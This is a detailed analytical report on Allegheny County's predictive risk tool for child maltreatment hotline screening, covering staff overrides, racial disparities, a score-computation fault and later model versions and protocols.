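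A third trial shows that a score can change decisions on high-risk children without a mandate. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score next to the usual case records ordered more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, while their decisions for the others changed little. Later maltreatment referrals fell. Part of that drop could be automatic, since a child in foster care is no longer at home, where a neighbour might report a concern.

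The decisions in Northampton County concerned services and placement, which come after the hotline. The result therefore suggests that carrying out Allegheny County's idea of sharing the score with the managers of investigations could raise removals among high-scoring children, even without a default.

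## How screeners and supervisors used and overrode the tool

When Allegheny County receives a GPS referral, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Both can disagree with the score. Under V1, supervisors closed more than a third of the referrals that the software had marked for "mandatory" investigation, so they clearly weren't just following the tool. It is harder to tell whether their overrides made the decisions better or fairer.

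### The two human checks

The screener takes the report, looks up everyone named in it, and rates the referral for risk and safety before running the tool. The software locks these ratings once the score appears. One screener asked the county's evaluators, Hornby Zeller Associates, for a way to change the ratings afterwards. That would have made it impossible to tell a screener's own view from a reaction to the score.

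Accounts differ on whether screeners settle on a recommendation before running the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed staff at work for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, and describe screeners making a recommendation, then running the tool and passing the report and score to a supervisor. Hornby Zeller's evaluators describe the score as informing the recommendation, but three screeners told them they had made up their minds before running the tool. If that was common, the score influenced decisions mostly through the supervisor.

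Only some disagreements with the tool take extra work.

| Disagreement | What staff must do |
|---|---|
| Closing a referral under the high-risk protocol | Get a supervisor's explicit approval, with a written reason |
| Investigating a referral under the low-risk protocol (since November 2018) | Override the default, without needing a supervisor's approval |
| Going against a score that triggers neither protocol | Nothing extra |

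The second row follows Rittenhouse and colleagues. The county is vaguer, saying only that supervisors have discretion to override both defaults. Either way, a written reason is required only for a decision not to investigate a family.

The third row covers most referrals. Under V1, it also covered a family with a re-referral score of 20 and a placement score of 17. Staff could close that family's referral without explaining why, and no count of overrides includes such decisions.

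For a while in late 2017, staff also sorted referrals before they had scores. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) said in its 2019 FAQ that turnover, medical leave and a rise in calls had left the unit short-staffed. Staff stopped following the full procedure and put incoming calls into three piles: serious, possibly serious and probably not serious. Some referrals in the last pile turned out to have high-risk scores when staff ran the tool, sometimes a week or two later. The frontline managers hadn't reported the problem, and DHS admits that it was lucky to notice. It brought in extra support and began to monitor how long each step took.

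### How often supervisors overrode the default

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) gave the first published estimate of how often supervisors overrode mandatory screen-ins. It found that they had overridden about a quarter of them, according to the county's 2024 research review. Two of the tool's developers co-wrote the paper.

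DHS's own figures are higher. Supervisors closed 37% of these referrals in the tool's first full year and 39% over the two years from December 2016 to November 2018. If the two years had similar numbers of referrals, the rate in the second year would have been about 41%, so staff were evidently not becoming more willing to accept the default as they got used to it.

The gap between a quarter and 37% is too wide to come from rounding. The researchers may have looked at an earlier period, counted children instead of referrals, or included families with whom the county was already working. One screener told Hornby Zeller that such families always scored high or mandatory, and the county accepts new reports about them automatically, so including them would lower the override rate. DHS's figures are safer to use because they cover nearly all of V1 and come with dates.

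There is less evidence about later versions. In its April 2024 review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that supervisors override the default selections "regularly" but gave no figure.

DHS offered one explanation for the V1 rate. Many of the children in these referrals were older, and screening staff did not see the allegations as abuse or neglect. The model gave these children high scores because of their long histories with child protection and other services. DHS didn't regard the scores as mistakes, because such children do face a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm. But it also wondered whether to steer these teenagers away from child protection and towards other help. This suggests that supervisors lack a good option for a teenager who is in real trouble but not mistreated at home, because they can only investigate the parents or close the referral.

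The department was nevertheless disappointed. It had chosen a default with an override because it worried that the score would have too much power. In 2019 it concluded that these "nudges" had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores.

Staff also disagreed with the tool by investigating families with low scores. Under V1 the investigation rate rose only from 31% for low scores to 42% for medium scores and 61% at the top of the scale. Investigations of low-scoring referrals don't count as overrides because V1 had no low-risk default, but a worker who investigates a referral that scored 3 disagrees with the tool as much as one who closes a referral that scored 19.

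### What staff went by

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the tool's score with the screeners' own ratings. A screener rates the level of risk and the severity of the threat to the child's safety, each from 1 to 3. The product of the two ratings ranges from 1 to 9. Staff decisions followed this product more closely than they followed the tool's score.

Screeners' ratings were almost bound to match their recommendations more closely than V1's scores did, because the same person produced both from the same phone call, while V1's scores didn't reflect the current allegation. A screener who had already decided to close a referral could also rate it low to match. The finding is therefore good evidence that staff weren't deferring to the tool, but it doesn't show that their judgment was better. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that staff distrusted high scores partly because they couldn't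 see what caused them.

Hornby Zeller surveyed the screeners twice. Sixteen of the 21 screeners answered the first survey, in September 2016, and 18 answered the second, in early 2017. In the second survey, seven said they always or almost always used the score to inform their recommendation, six said they used it occasionally, and five said they rarely or never did. The answers to the first survey were similar (seven, four and five).

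Half of the 18 respondents were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. Thirteen occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong, and two others saw one frequently. Nine said they told a supervisor when this happened. One complained that the score often had nothing to do with the situation at hand, and another that the tool, unlike screeners, couldn't recognise out-of-date information. More than 60% rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score, mostly because they had already searched them.

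These surveys covered nearly everybody in the unit, so the small numbers matter less than they would in a sample. But the staff were describing their own habits, within months of the launch, to evaluators their employer had hired. Screeners who thought they should be using the tool may have overstated how much they used it.

Some of the mistrust came from different meanings of "risk". A member of DHS's staff told the evaluators that screeners understood it as imminent danger of serious harm, whereas V1's scores estimated risk over the next two years. Telling staff that the score is accurate doesn't settle the disagreement, because they are judging immediate danger.

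Anna Kawakami of Carnegie Mellon University, who also worked on the study by Cheng and colleagues, led a study in which researchers watched and interviewed screeners (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022). According to the county's 2024 review, they found that staff used the details of an allegation to form an explanation of what was causing a family's problems, and relied on the score or overruled it depending on whether it fitted that explanation. In an invented example, a father's jail record would matter a lot to a screener if he had just moved back in, and much less if the caller said that he had left years ago and the children never saw him. The tool counts the record in both cases if the screener lists him on the referral.

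The screeners knew little about how the tool worked. In the 2017 survey, 17 of 18 had said they understood what the score was predicting, and 16 that they understood the data behind it. Yet Kawakami and colleagues found that staff did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain the system. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes this guessing as a collaborative "game". Staff may have forgotten their training, or new people may have arrived, but it is also easy to tick a box saying that one understands something, so observation is better evidence here than the survey.

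Screeners who experiment with the tool to learn how it works may draw the wrong conclusions. It uses more than 100 overlapping predictors, so removing one adult from a referral changes many of them at once, but the screener sees only whether the score changes and by how much.

Some screeners also felt pressure to follow the tool's recommendations, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. This could be true even with an override rate of 39%, because the supervisor makes the override and a screener who expects to have to argue for one may not try. Such cases would be among the 61% of referrals that staff investigated, where nobody recorded a disagreement.

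Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that DHS discounted their feedback on the tool. But DHS had added a function for reporting surprising scores, and it made at least one change to V2 at screeners' request, using the current allegation as a predictor. So screeners had some influence over the model as well as over individual decisions, even if those who complained couldn't see it.

### The racial gap with staff and without them

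Cheng and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. They used the county's records, from August 2016 to 2018, of children in referrals that staff were free to investigate or close. They counted every child with a score of 15 to 20, which V1 labelled high, as investigated. They counted the rest as closed, including children with medium scores, for whom the tool gave staff no clear recommendation.

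In a simulation, the tool's decisions alone would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool actually investigated 62% of Black children and 53% of White children, a gap of 9 points.

In April 2022, county employees told the researchers that they had used the wrong files. One problem was an ID number that sometimes covered more than one child. The county sent new data, which also corrected some scores that the software had got wrong, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran the full analysis with it. The number of child records from after the launch fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the racial gaps hardly changed, at 17.9 points for the simulated tool and 7.1 for staff.

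Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about whether the tool or staff were more accurate after new data reversed their first result. Judged by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5% in the first analysis. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. The researchers also doubted that the comparison was fair to staff, since screeners weren't trying to predict those outcomes.

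The finding about race therefore holds up fairly well whichever data are used, but it depends on what "the tool alone" is assumed to do. The simulated policy investigated about 59% of the Black and White children, while staff investigated about 47%. Investigating more families can by itself widen the racial gap. The table shows a test of this with the corrected data. The first three rows come from the published counts, and the last two are calculated from them.

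| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory group only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |
| Tool alone, same total as staff | 54% | 39% | 15 |
| Staff, same rate for both races at each score level | 49% | 45% | 4 |

The fourth row simulates investigating the whole mandatory group and a random 61% of the other high scorers, which matches the total that staff investigated. The racial gap is still about twice the real one. Cheng and colleagues were right that a county simply following V1's scores would have investigated Black and White children at much more unequal rates than its staff did.

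The last row bears on their explanation that staff narrowed the gap by assessing each referral as a whole and adjusting for the tool's limitations. It applies the county's V1 investigation rates (61% for mandatory scores, 47% for other high scores, 42% for medium and 31% for low) to the Black and White children at each level, which gives a gap of only 4 points. Most of the narrowing could therefore have happened without any special skill or concern about race. Staff followed the score loosely, which reproduces only part of the racial gap in it, and deciding by coin toss would have produced no gap at all.

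The actual gap was 7 points rather than 4, so staff probably investigated Black children somewhat more often than White children with similar scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the same pattern at every level of risk, using a different version of the scores. The calculation is rough because the county's rates count referrals while the table counts children, and the dates differ slightly. A higher rate also doesn't prove bias, since the allegations may have differed. But it is some evidence against the idea that staff were correcting the tool in favour of Black families.

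Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, dismiss the simulation as "purely theoretical" because the tool was not designed to work without human supervision. In 2018, Chouldechova and colleagues had already ruled out full automation until a system could assess every relevant risk, because V1 didn't use the allegation and so could miss an acute incident that needed an immediate visit.

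Cheng and colleagues accept that the tool was meant to assist staff. They ran the simulation because critics, including Eubanks, feared that a county might one day automate screening, for example to save money. The developers are right that the result doesn't show whether the tool made the county's decisions more or less equal. Showing that requires comparing them with the decisions of staff who don't have the tool, which Rittenhouse and colleagues attempted.

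The simulation is not purely theoretical, though, because the county already had a default that applied unless someone objected, and in 2019 it was considering strengthening it. If DHS had made the mandatory rule impossible to override and changed nothing else, staff would have had to investigate the 39% of high-risk referrals that they closed. Assuming supervisors closed high-risk referrals about Black and White children at the same rate, the investigation rate would have risen by about 13 points for Black children and 8 for White children, widening the gap from 7 points to nearly 12. The gap would grow less if supervisors were more likely to close referrals about White families, as the pattern above suggests. Black and White families with the same score would then be treated more equally, but the overall gap would still widen because a larger share of Black children have high scores.

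A wider gap would be a reason to reject such a rule only if the extra investigations of Black families were unwarranted. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that differences in need or danger may justify a gap, but their data can't show how much of this gap was justified.

### What an override rate can show

Supervisors closed 39% of referrals in the mandatory group. Staff would have investigated those referrals if supervisors had accepted every default. The group held about 24% of referrals, so overrides changed the outcome of about 9% of GPS referrals, or around 1,100 a year at the 2017 volume. The default itself probably changed fewer outcomes, since the difference between the top two score groups gave an estimate of about 400.

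The override rate doesn't show how many investigations the default caused, so that estimate had to come from another source. For example, three hypothetical offices might each have 100 high-risk referrals.

| Office | Investigations without the default | Investigations with it | Override rate | Decisions that the default changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 61 | 39% | 0 |
| B | 47 | 61 | 39% | 14 |
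| C | 20 | 61 | 39% | 41 |

Supervisors in all three offices override the default at the same rate. In office A the rule has no effect, because staff follow it only when they already agree with it. In office C it has roughly tripled the number of families under investigation, but the override rate doesn't show this. A rate of zero would be equally ambiguous, since it could mean that supervisors were afraid to object or that the model picked only families whom anyone would investigate.

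The rate also covers human influence only on the final decision. When staff put calls into piles in late 2017, they delayed help for some high-scoring families without overriding anything. The published rates record only the outcome, so they can't be used to tell whether a supervisor overruled the screener or agreed with the screener that the score was wrong. DHS would have to publish the screener's recommendation next to the supervisor's decision to make that distinction possible.

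Judging whether an override was right requires comparing what happened to the child with what would have happened after an investigation, which is unknown for the closed referrals. There is some evidence on disagreements in the other direction, where staff investigated families with low scores. Investigators, who never saw the score, decided to open a case for services in 35% of these investigations, compared with 45% in the mandatory group. Neither group represents all families with similar scores, because staff had left out the low-scoring and high-scoring families who worried them least.

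A difference of only ten points suggests that screeners had found families with real needs among those the model ranked lowest. But the model predicts court-ordered removals, and the threshold for opening a case is much lower. The figures are therefore consistent with the model ranking the most serious dangers well and screeners being good at noticing families who need help.

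## What happened when the tool showed wrong scores

From August 2016 to February 2019, a software fault gave many families the wrong score, and screeners didn't know. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided. Because the wrong scores often disagreed with the families' records, the researchers could examine whether staff were following the score or the records. An ordinary screening decision can't show this, since a family's score normally reflects its records.

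### What went wrong

When a call came in, the software computed some of the model's predictors incorrectly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) attributes this mainly to database queries that returned zero when the true value was higher. For example, a query could return zero for a child with three earlier referrals.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) probably described the same fault in its 2019 FAQ. Some predictors searched the tables that hold finished records, but during a call the data were still in temporary tables. DHS presented this as a technical lesson and didn't say the fault had produced wrong scores.

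A false zero usually made a family's score too low, because most records raise the score, but it could also make the score too high. DHS says that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, so some of them would have scored too high if the software missed those benefits.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) dates the fault's repair to 1 February 2019, two months after V2 replaced V1. The county told the Associated Press that the fault had lasted more than two years (*An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, WHYY). In its 2024 research review, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services placed the fault in the tool's first year. The longer period is more likely because the 2022 study gives an exact repair date and the county had already confirmed the length.

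Neither study reports how many scores were wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the shown and the corrected score for 14,475 referrals that staff were free to decide, from December 2016 to July 2018. At that pace, about 21,700 such referrals would have gone through the faulty system before the repair. Errors were common. Cheng and Chouldechova found that screeners were more likely to see a score that was too low than one that was correct or too high. Most errors were probably small, since De-Arteaga and colleagues say that the two scores were usually equal or very close, and the shown score averaged roughly 13.4 instead of 14.4. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found families whose placement score was more than 12 points too low.

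The mandatory screen-in label appeared on 1,494 of the 14,475 referrals, or about 10%, compared with 24% in the developers' historical data. Some of the difference probably comes from the fault, and some from the sample, which leaves out families already under investigation, who tend to score high. If 10% is closer to what staff saw, supervisors overrode the default about 330 times a year in these referrals, compared with the 1,100 a year implied by the 24%.

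### Why the fault works as an experiment

Nobody could ethically give screeners wrong scores on purpose to see what they would do. The fault did it by accident, and it allows two comparisons. Comparing families with the same corrected score but different shown scores measures the weight of the number. If $S$ is the corrected score, $\tilde S$ the shown score and $D$ is 1 when staff investigate, that weight is

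$$w=E[D\mid \tilde S=a,\ S=s]-E[D\mid \tilde S=b,\ S=s]$$

Suppose two groups of families should all have scored 19, but the screen showed 19 for one group and 12 for the other. If staff investigated 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, the higher displayed score raised the investigation rate by 20 percentage points. If they investigated the same share of both, they were ignoring the displayed score. Comparing families with the same displayed score but different corrected scores measures how much staff relied on other information.

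The fault did not affect families at random, although both comparisons assume it did. A query can only return a false zero for a family that has something on file, so families with long records were more likely to be affected. Cheng and Chouldechova warn that the "non-random nature of the glitch" makes it hard to use as a natural experiment.

### Decisions on shown and corrected scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 scored referrals, up to December 2017, that staff were free to decide whether to investigate. They compared these with referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was in use. For the earlier period they could use only the corrected score, because nobody can reproduce the fault on old referrals.

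Staff investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the launch, but afterward they chose more of the highest-scoring families and fewer of those with low and moderate scores. The table shows what happened around the mandatory cutoff.

| Referrals | Investigated |
|---|---|
| Corrected score met the mandatory rule, before the tool | 58% |
| Corrected score met the mandatory rule, after the launch | 71% |
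| Staff saw the mandatory label | 66% |
| Staff saw the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) lists several policy changes that came with the tool's launch, including the relaxed rule on field screens. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the tool with the rise from 58% to 71% because the county seemed to them to have changed no policies at the time. The relaxed rule mostly concerned young children in referrals that staff weren't already sending to investigation, so it probably can't explain the whole rise.

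Staff decisions followed the corrected score more closely than the score shown on the screen. Staff investigated about 30% of the families with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest corrected scores. Among families with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose shown score was too low and about 30% of the others.

Most surprisingly, among families whose corrected score met the mandatory rule, staff investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. Taken literally, this means neither the number nor the label affected how often staff investigated these families.

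Families who lost the label through the fault were investigated as often as families who kept it, which suggests that the label didn't cause the rise from 58% to 71%. Something else about the launch, such as the new duty to make a formal recommendation, may have raised the rate for all of them. Alternatively, the fault may have mostly hidden the labels of families with the longest records, whom staff would have investigated more often anyway. In that case, the label did affect decisions, even though the two groups were investigated at the same rate.

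The label seems to have influenced staff somewhat, because they investigated 57% of the families who got it by mistake, compared with 47% of families in V1's next score group down. Roughly a third of the labels may have been wrong, if staff investigated 71% of correctly labelled families and 66% of all labelled families. That estimate rests on rounded figures and could easily be several points off.

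### Experience and race

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff coped well with the wrong scores because they had learned to read the county's records before the tool existed, and asked whether newer workers would do the same. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups: 11 senior screeners who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the tool's launch, 16 junior screeners who started after it, and 49 temporary screeners.

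Experienced screeners did not compensate better for wrong scores. When the tool showed too low a score and the referral had no mandatory label, the chance of investigation was about 14 percentage points higher for senior and temporary screeners, and 15 for junior ones, than when the same score was correct. The difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.91). Supervisors approved 5 points fewer of the mandatory referrals with overstated scores when a senior screener had handled them, but the difference between groups of screeners could also be chance (p = 0.24).

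Senior screeners sent more families to investigation than junior screeners at every score the tool showed. At a score of 13, close to the average, the regression estimated a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap fell to 6 after controlling for the allegations, the people on the referral, the month and the supervisor. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex referrals to experienced screeners, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Junior screeners also followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point in the score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in their chance of investigating, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

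The fault more often made scores too high for White children and too low for Black children, so the displayed scores were probably less racially unequal than the correct ones would have been.

While the fault lasted, staff investigated referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than referrals about White children with the same shown score. When Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error, the gap fell to 0.2 points. They attribute the gap partly to the fault, but after the repair, from February to December 2019, the gap at the same shown score was 5.5 points.

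Their other explanation, that referrals about Black and White children differ in the allegations and the people involved, fits both periods. Adjusting for those differences reduces the later gap to 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But this result doesn't settle whether staff treated similar families alike. For the most common allegation, substance abuse by a parent or caregiver, staff were about 10% more likely to investigate when the child was Black. Cheng and Chouldechova also accept that their method would understate the role of race if the score reproduces past bias.

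### Whether staff caught the errors

In its 2024 review, DHS concluded from the episode that screeners "did not blindly follow the algorithm". That conclusion is well supported, but there is less support for the stronger claim that staff recognised wrong scores and corrected them.

Three explanations are possible, and they make different predictions about families whose score was wrong, compared with families whose identical score was right.

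| | Shown score too low | Shown score too high |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognised the errors | more investigations | fewer |
| Staff relied mostly on the call and the records | more investigations | fewer |
| Investigations added records, which raised the corrected score | more investigations | little difference |
| Observed, allowing for referral characteristics | 12 points more | 4 points fewer |

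The first two can't be told apart from decisions alone, because a screener who had never looked at the score would still investigate families with long records more often, as staff already did before August 2016.

The third explanation is that the researchers recalculated the scores later, using data that had kept changing. DHS says in its FAQ that the county had no snapshot of how complete a record was at the time of the call. If an investigator visited a family and identified another adult in the home, that person's history could raise the corrected score. The original score would then look too low because of the investigation.

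De-Arteaga and colleagues note that adults' roles can change as a case develops, but they expected this to matter less than the false zeros. They may be right, but staff seemed to correct low scores much more than high ones, which is a reason to doubt it. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest another plausible explanation for this difference, that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. Recalculating the scores using only the people and records on file at the time of the call would help decide between the two explanations.

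Investigators' decisions provide some support for the idea that staff had spotted real need. Investigators did not see any scores. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened cases for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. But an open case also generates records, so the same doubt applies.

Most errors were also too small for screeners to notice, such as a 13 instead of a 14, and errors that small have little effect. In Cheng and Chouldechova's regression for these referrals, each point on the scale is associated with a change of about 1.1 percentage points in the chance of investigation. An average error of one point would therefore have changed about 1% of decisions, or some 130 a year at the 2017 volume of GPS referrals. The actual effect could be larger, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in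 the average and because some families crossed the mandatory cutoff. It could also be smaller if the regression overstates the effect of the score itself.

Referrals wrongly labelled mandatory were still investigated by default. Staff closed 43% of them without an investigation, compared with 34% of all referrals labelled mandatory, so they treated them somewhat differently. The other 57% were investigated, and it is unknown how many of those would have been investigated without the label.

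### Who could have noticed

Researchers had checked the software just before the launch by scoring the same old, de-identified records in the county's system and in their own. Because those records were already complete, the test couldn't reveal a fault that occurred only while a call was in progress and the data sat in temporary tables.

DHS managers then reviewed monthly quality reports, but the department later called its initial checks insufficient. The software saved too few of its intermediate calculations for staff to trace a predictor to its source. Each predictor also had its own script, so when a mistake affected several predictors, staff had to fix each affected script separately. By 2019 the department was building an automatic alert for predictors whose values shifted unexpectedly.

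Most screeners told the county's evaluators in early 2017 that some scores seemed wrong, but the fault lasted another two years. V1 did not use the current allegation, so many correct scores must have looked wrong too. A screener who saw three earlier referrals in a family's file couldn't see that the model had counted none. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, though it might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records.

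Parents whose scores were too high had the strongest reason to object, but Fortune (2023) reported that the county doesn't let families or their lawyers see the scores. Larimer County planned to share scores with families if it adopted its own tool, according to WHYY. A score wouldn't help a parent much without the records used to calculate it.

A mistake in the choice of outcome would be even harder to find. In both studies, a "correct" score is the one the model would have given with the right inputs, so it still reflects any bias in the removals the model learned from. Staff might agree with a biased score, since they read the same county records.

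Screeners noticed the weakness of the re-referral outcome because they heard the calls that scored high. They can't tell from the calls when a court has removed a child who could safely have stayed at home, so people have to find those mistakes by comparing the scores with evidence from outside the agency, such as hospital records.

Some agencies with similar tools would depend on the tools' developers to deal with even an ordinary software fault. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC 17 News, the head of Los Angeles County's child welfare department couldn't explain how its screening tool worked, and a Larimer County official didn't know which variables her county's tool used.

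## Later versions and the rule for low scores

The county repaired the software fault in February 2019, partway through about eleven months of changes to the tool. Over that period it also revised the model three times, redesigned the screen and created a new rule for families with low scores. A family reported in the autumn of 2018 and again a year later could get a different result even if nothing about the family had changed.

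### Five changes in eleven months

DHS and the developers published their reasons for V2 in 2019, and Rittenhouse and colleagues list the later versions. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation for the county, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), gives the exact date of the last change.

| Date | Change | What it altered | Stated reason | Who gives the date |
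|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | V1 | everything was new | more consistent use of county records | all accounts |
| November or December 2018 | V2, with the first low-risk protocol | model, display and policy | staff reactions, hospital records, changed data | Rittenhouse and colleagues say November, Allegheny County Department of Human Services December |
| January 2019 | update of the V2 model | model | a change in the available data | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
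| 1 February 2019 | repair of the fault | software | wrong scores | Cheng and Chouldechova |
| July 2019 | V3 | model | none given | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| 26 October 2019 | wider low-risk protocol | policy, perhaps more | none given | Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |

DHS says V1 ran through November 2018, so a V2 launch at the very end of that month would fit both dates. The October 2019 entry includes "perhaps more" because Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince mention "substantial systematic changes" to the tool and describe the low-risk rule as only one of them.

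V2 introduced LASSO and a model that predicts only placement, but the developers also had to drop most of the behavioural health predictors. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that the county's systems had begun to define and group mental health diagnoses differently, and nobody could match the old categories to the new ones. The developers planned to bring the predictors back in a form that would record the type and severity of services and whether a person had received any under each diagnostic category. It is unclear whether V3 did this. If so, it restored the kind of predictor that people worried about disability discrimination object to most.

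The developers also wanted the new screen to show staff that this was "a new and improved model". DHS was disappointed that supervisors had overridden so many of V1's mandatory screen-ins, so the redesign was partly an attempt to win staff over.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) attributes V2 to an independent impact evaluation and its own commitment to improving the tool. The developers don't give this explanation in their V2 report, which describes independent evaluations as still under way. The county published the first evaluation in April 2019, four months after V2 went live. DHS may have seen early results, but staff reactions and the loss of data are better documented as causes of the change.

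DHS gives no specific reason for widening the low-risk protocol, but in 2019 it was already considering a stronger approach to very low scores.

The table's date for V3 is uncertain. Rittenhouse and colleagues say screeners saw V3 scores from July 2019, but the ACLU's auditors found a model they called V2.1 running in July 2021, with V3 replacing it by early 2023. Both can be right only if the two teams number the versions differently. In that case, the county changed the model at least once more after mid-2021, on a date neither team gives.

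As of October 2026, no change to either protocol after October 2019 was known. DHS gave the same limits in April 2024. Rittenhouse and colleagues still call V3 the most recent version in their study, which the journal accepted in May 2026. In September 2026, the county's web page on the tool described it as in use but did not mention versions or protocols. DHS could have made a change without announcing it.

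### How the low-risk protocol works

Under the low-risk protocol, the software hides the score, shows a low-risk label and sets the decision to screen-out. At first, a referral qualified if its highest score was 10 or lower and every child was at least 12 years old. The developers expected this to cover 4% of referrals. Rittenhouse and colleagues give the original limit as a score below 10 in one place and below 11 in another. Below 11 is probably right because the developers used it in their calculations.

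Since October 2019, a referral has qualified for the low-score rule if its highest score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. The county's field-screen rule from before the tool used the same age limit. DHS hasn't said whether it had that rule in mind.

Every child in the household has to meet both conditions, so one high score or one toddler rules out the whole family. By contrast, one high-scoring child can be enough to trigger the high-risk protocol. If 60% of children score 12 or lower, as the twenty equal groups imply, and siblings' scores are unrelated, the chance that a household meets the score condition is 60% with one child, 36% with two and 22% with three. Siblings' scores are in fact similar, so the chance falls less steeply than this. But larger families are still less likely to get the default that closes a referral and more likely to get the one that opens an investigation.

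Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the wider protocol covered 8.7% of children in GPS episodes, where an episode is one referral or several within 14 days. That is roughly double the developers' figure of 4%, although the developers counted referrals instead of children. When the evaluators applied the same model and rule to children reported from January 2015 to July 2016, 12.4% would have qualified. The share under the high-risk protocol rose from 22.0% in the earlier group to 25.4%. Reporters may have been naming families with more serious histories, or the county's records may have become more complete. Either way, children in the later period scored higher on a scale that the developers had fixed using older referrals.

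### How much the low-risk default changed

The evaluators also compared the raw rates at which staff investigated children in each group before the tool was introduced and after the October 2019 change.

| Children in GPS episodes | Before the tool | From late October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% |
| Low score, no protocol | 36% | 27% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% |

The investigation rate fell by 12 percentage points under the low-risk protocol. But it also fell by 9 points among low-scoring children whom the default didn't cover, presumably because someone in the household was too young. Most of the fall was therefore probably due to the low score itself or some other change in practice. The default seems to have lowered the rate by another 2 to 4 points, depending on whether one compares the falls in percentage points or in proportion to the starting rates.

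Applied to 8.7% of GPS referrals, that is about 0.2% to 0.3% of decisions, or about 25 to 40 a year at the 2017 volume. If the default had caused the whole 12-point fall, the figure would be about 120 a year. These estimates are rough because they mix children with referrals and because the pandemic began a few months after the rule changed.

The developers tested the original, narrower rule on old referrals that staff had investigated. In 7.6% of the referrals it would have marked low-risk, a court removed at least one child within two years. The rate for all the test referrals works out at about 21%. The removal rate among all low-scoring referrals is probably lower than 7.6%, because the test left out the ones that worried staff least, which they had closed without investigating. The wider rule covers higher scores and younger children, so its removal rate could be different.

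Staff investigated 339 children against the low-risk default, and the county accepted 16% of them for services. Before the tool, the county accepted 21% of the investigated children who would have met the same rule. If screeners had become better at spotting exceptions, the acceptance rate should have risen as investigations fell. But the rate also fell among the other low-scoring children, so the drop may be due to a general change in how readily the county accepted families.

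### The cost of disagreeing

Staff need a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk referral but not to investigate a low-risk one. Suppose screeners disagree with the default on 30 of every 100 referrals in each group, and the work of getting approval deters them a third of the time. They would investigate 30 of the low-risk referrals but close only 20 of the high-risk ones, so the approval requirement would lead to ten extra investigations for every 100 high-risk referrals.

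In practice, staff disagreed with the two defaults at almost the same rate. From late October 2019, they went against the high-risk default for 18% of children and the low-risk default for 19%. Before the tool, staff had closed referrals for 49% of the children who would have been high-risk and investigated 31% of those who would have been low-risk, so the high-risk default conflicted with their earlier decisions much more often. The approval rule probably helps to explain why they didn't go against it more.

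The 18% is also far below the 39% of mandatory referrals that supervisors closed under V1. Some of the difference comes from the method of counting, because an episode counts as investigated if staff screened in any referral in it, and 15% of the children belonged to families the county was already working with. But the gap is large, and V2 had also stopped showing staff the number behind the high-risk label.

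Staff have a good reason to find it harder to close a referral than to investigate it. If they wrongly close one, a child may stay in danger and nobody will look again unless somebody calls, whereas an investigator who finds nothing can leave. But the developers accept that an investigation can do damage, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists fewer intrusive investigations of families unlikely to have maltreated a child among the tool's main objectives. A default that staff can ignore without explanation does little to reduce such investigations.

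DHS collects written reasons when supervisors override the default to investigate a high-risk family, so it can look for patterns in the model's mistakes. If screeners don't have to explain why they investigated a low-risk family, DHS has no comparable record of what the model missed.

### How a revision changes a family's result

In the developers' example of two children, V1 would show a score of 15 because of the re-referral model, while the placement model alone would give 12. Suppose the children are 8 and 10, their placement scores never change, and somebody makes the same complaint about them three times. The ages and call dates are invented.

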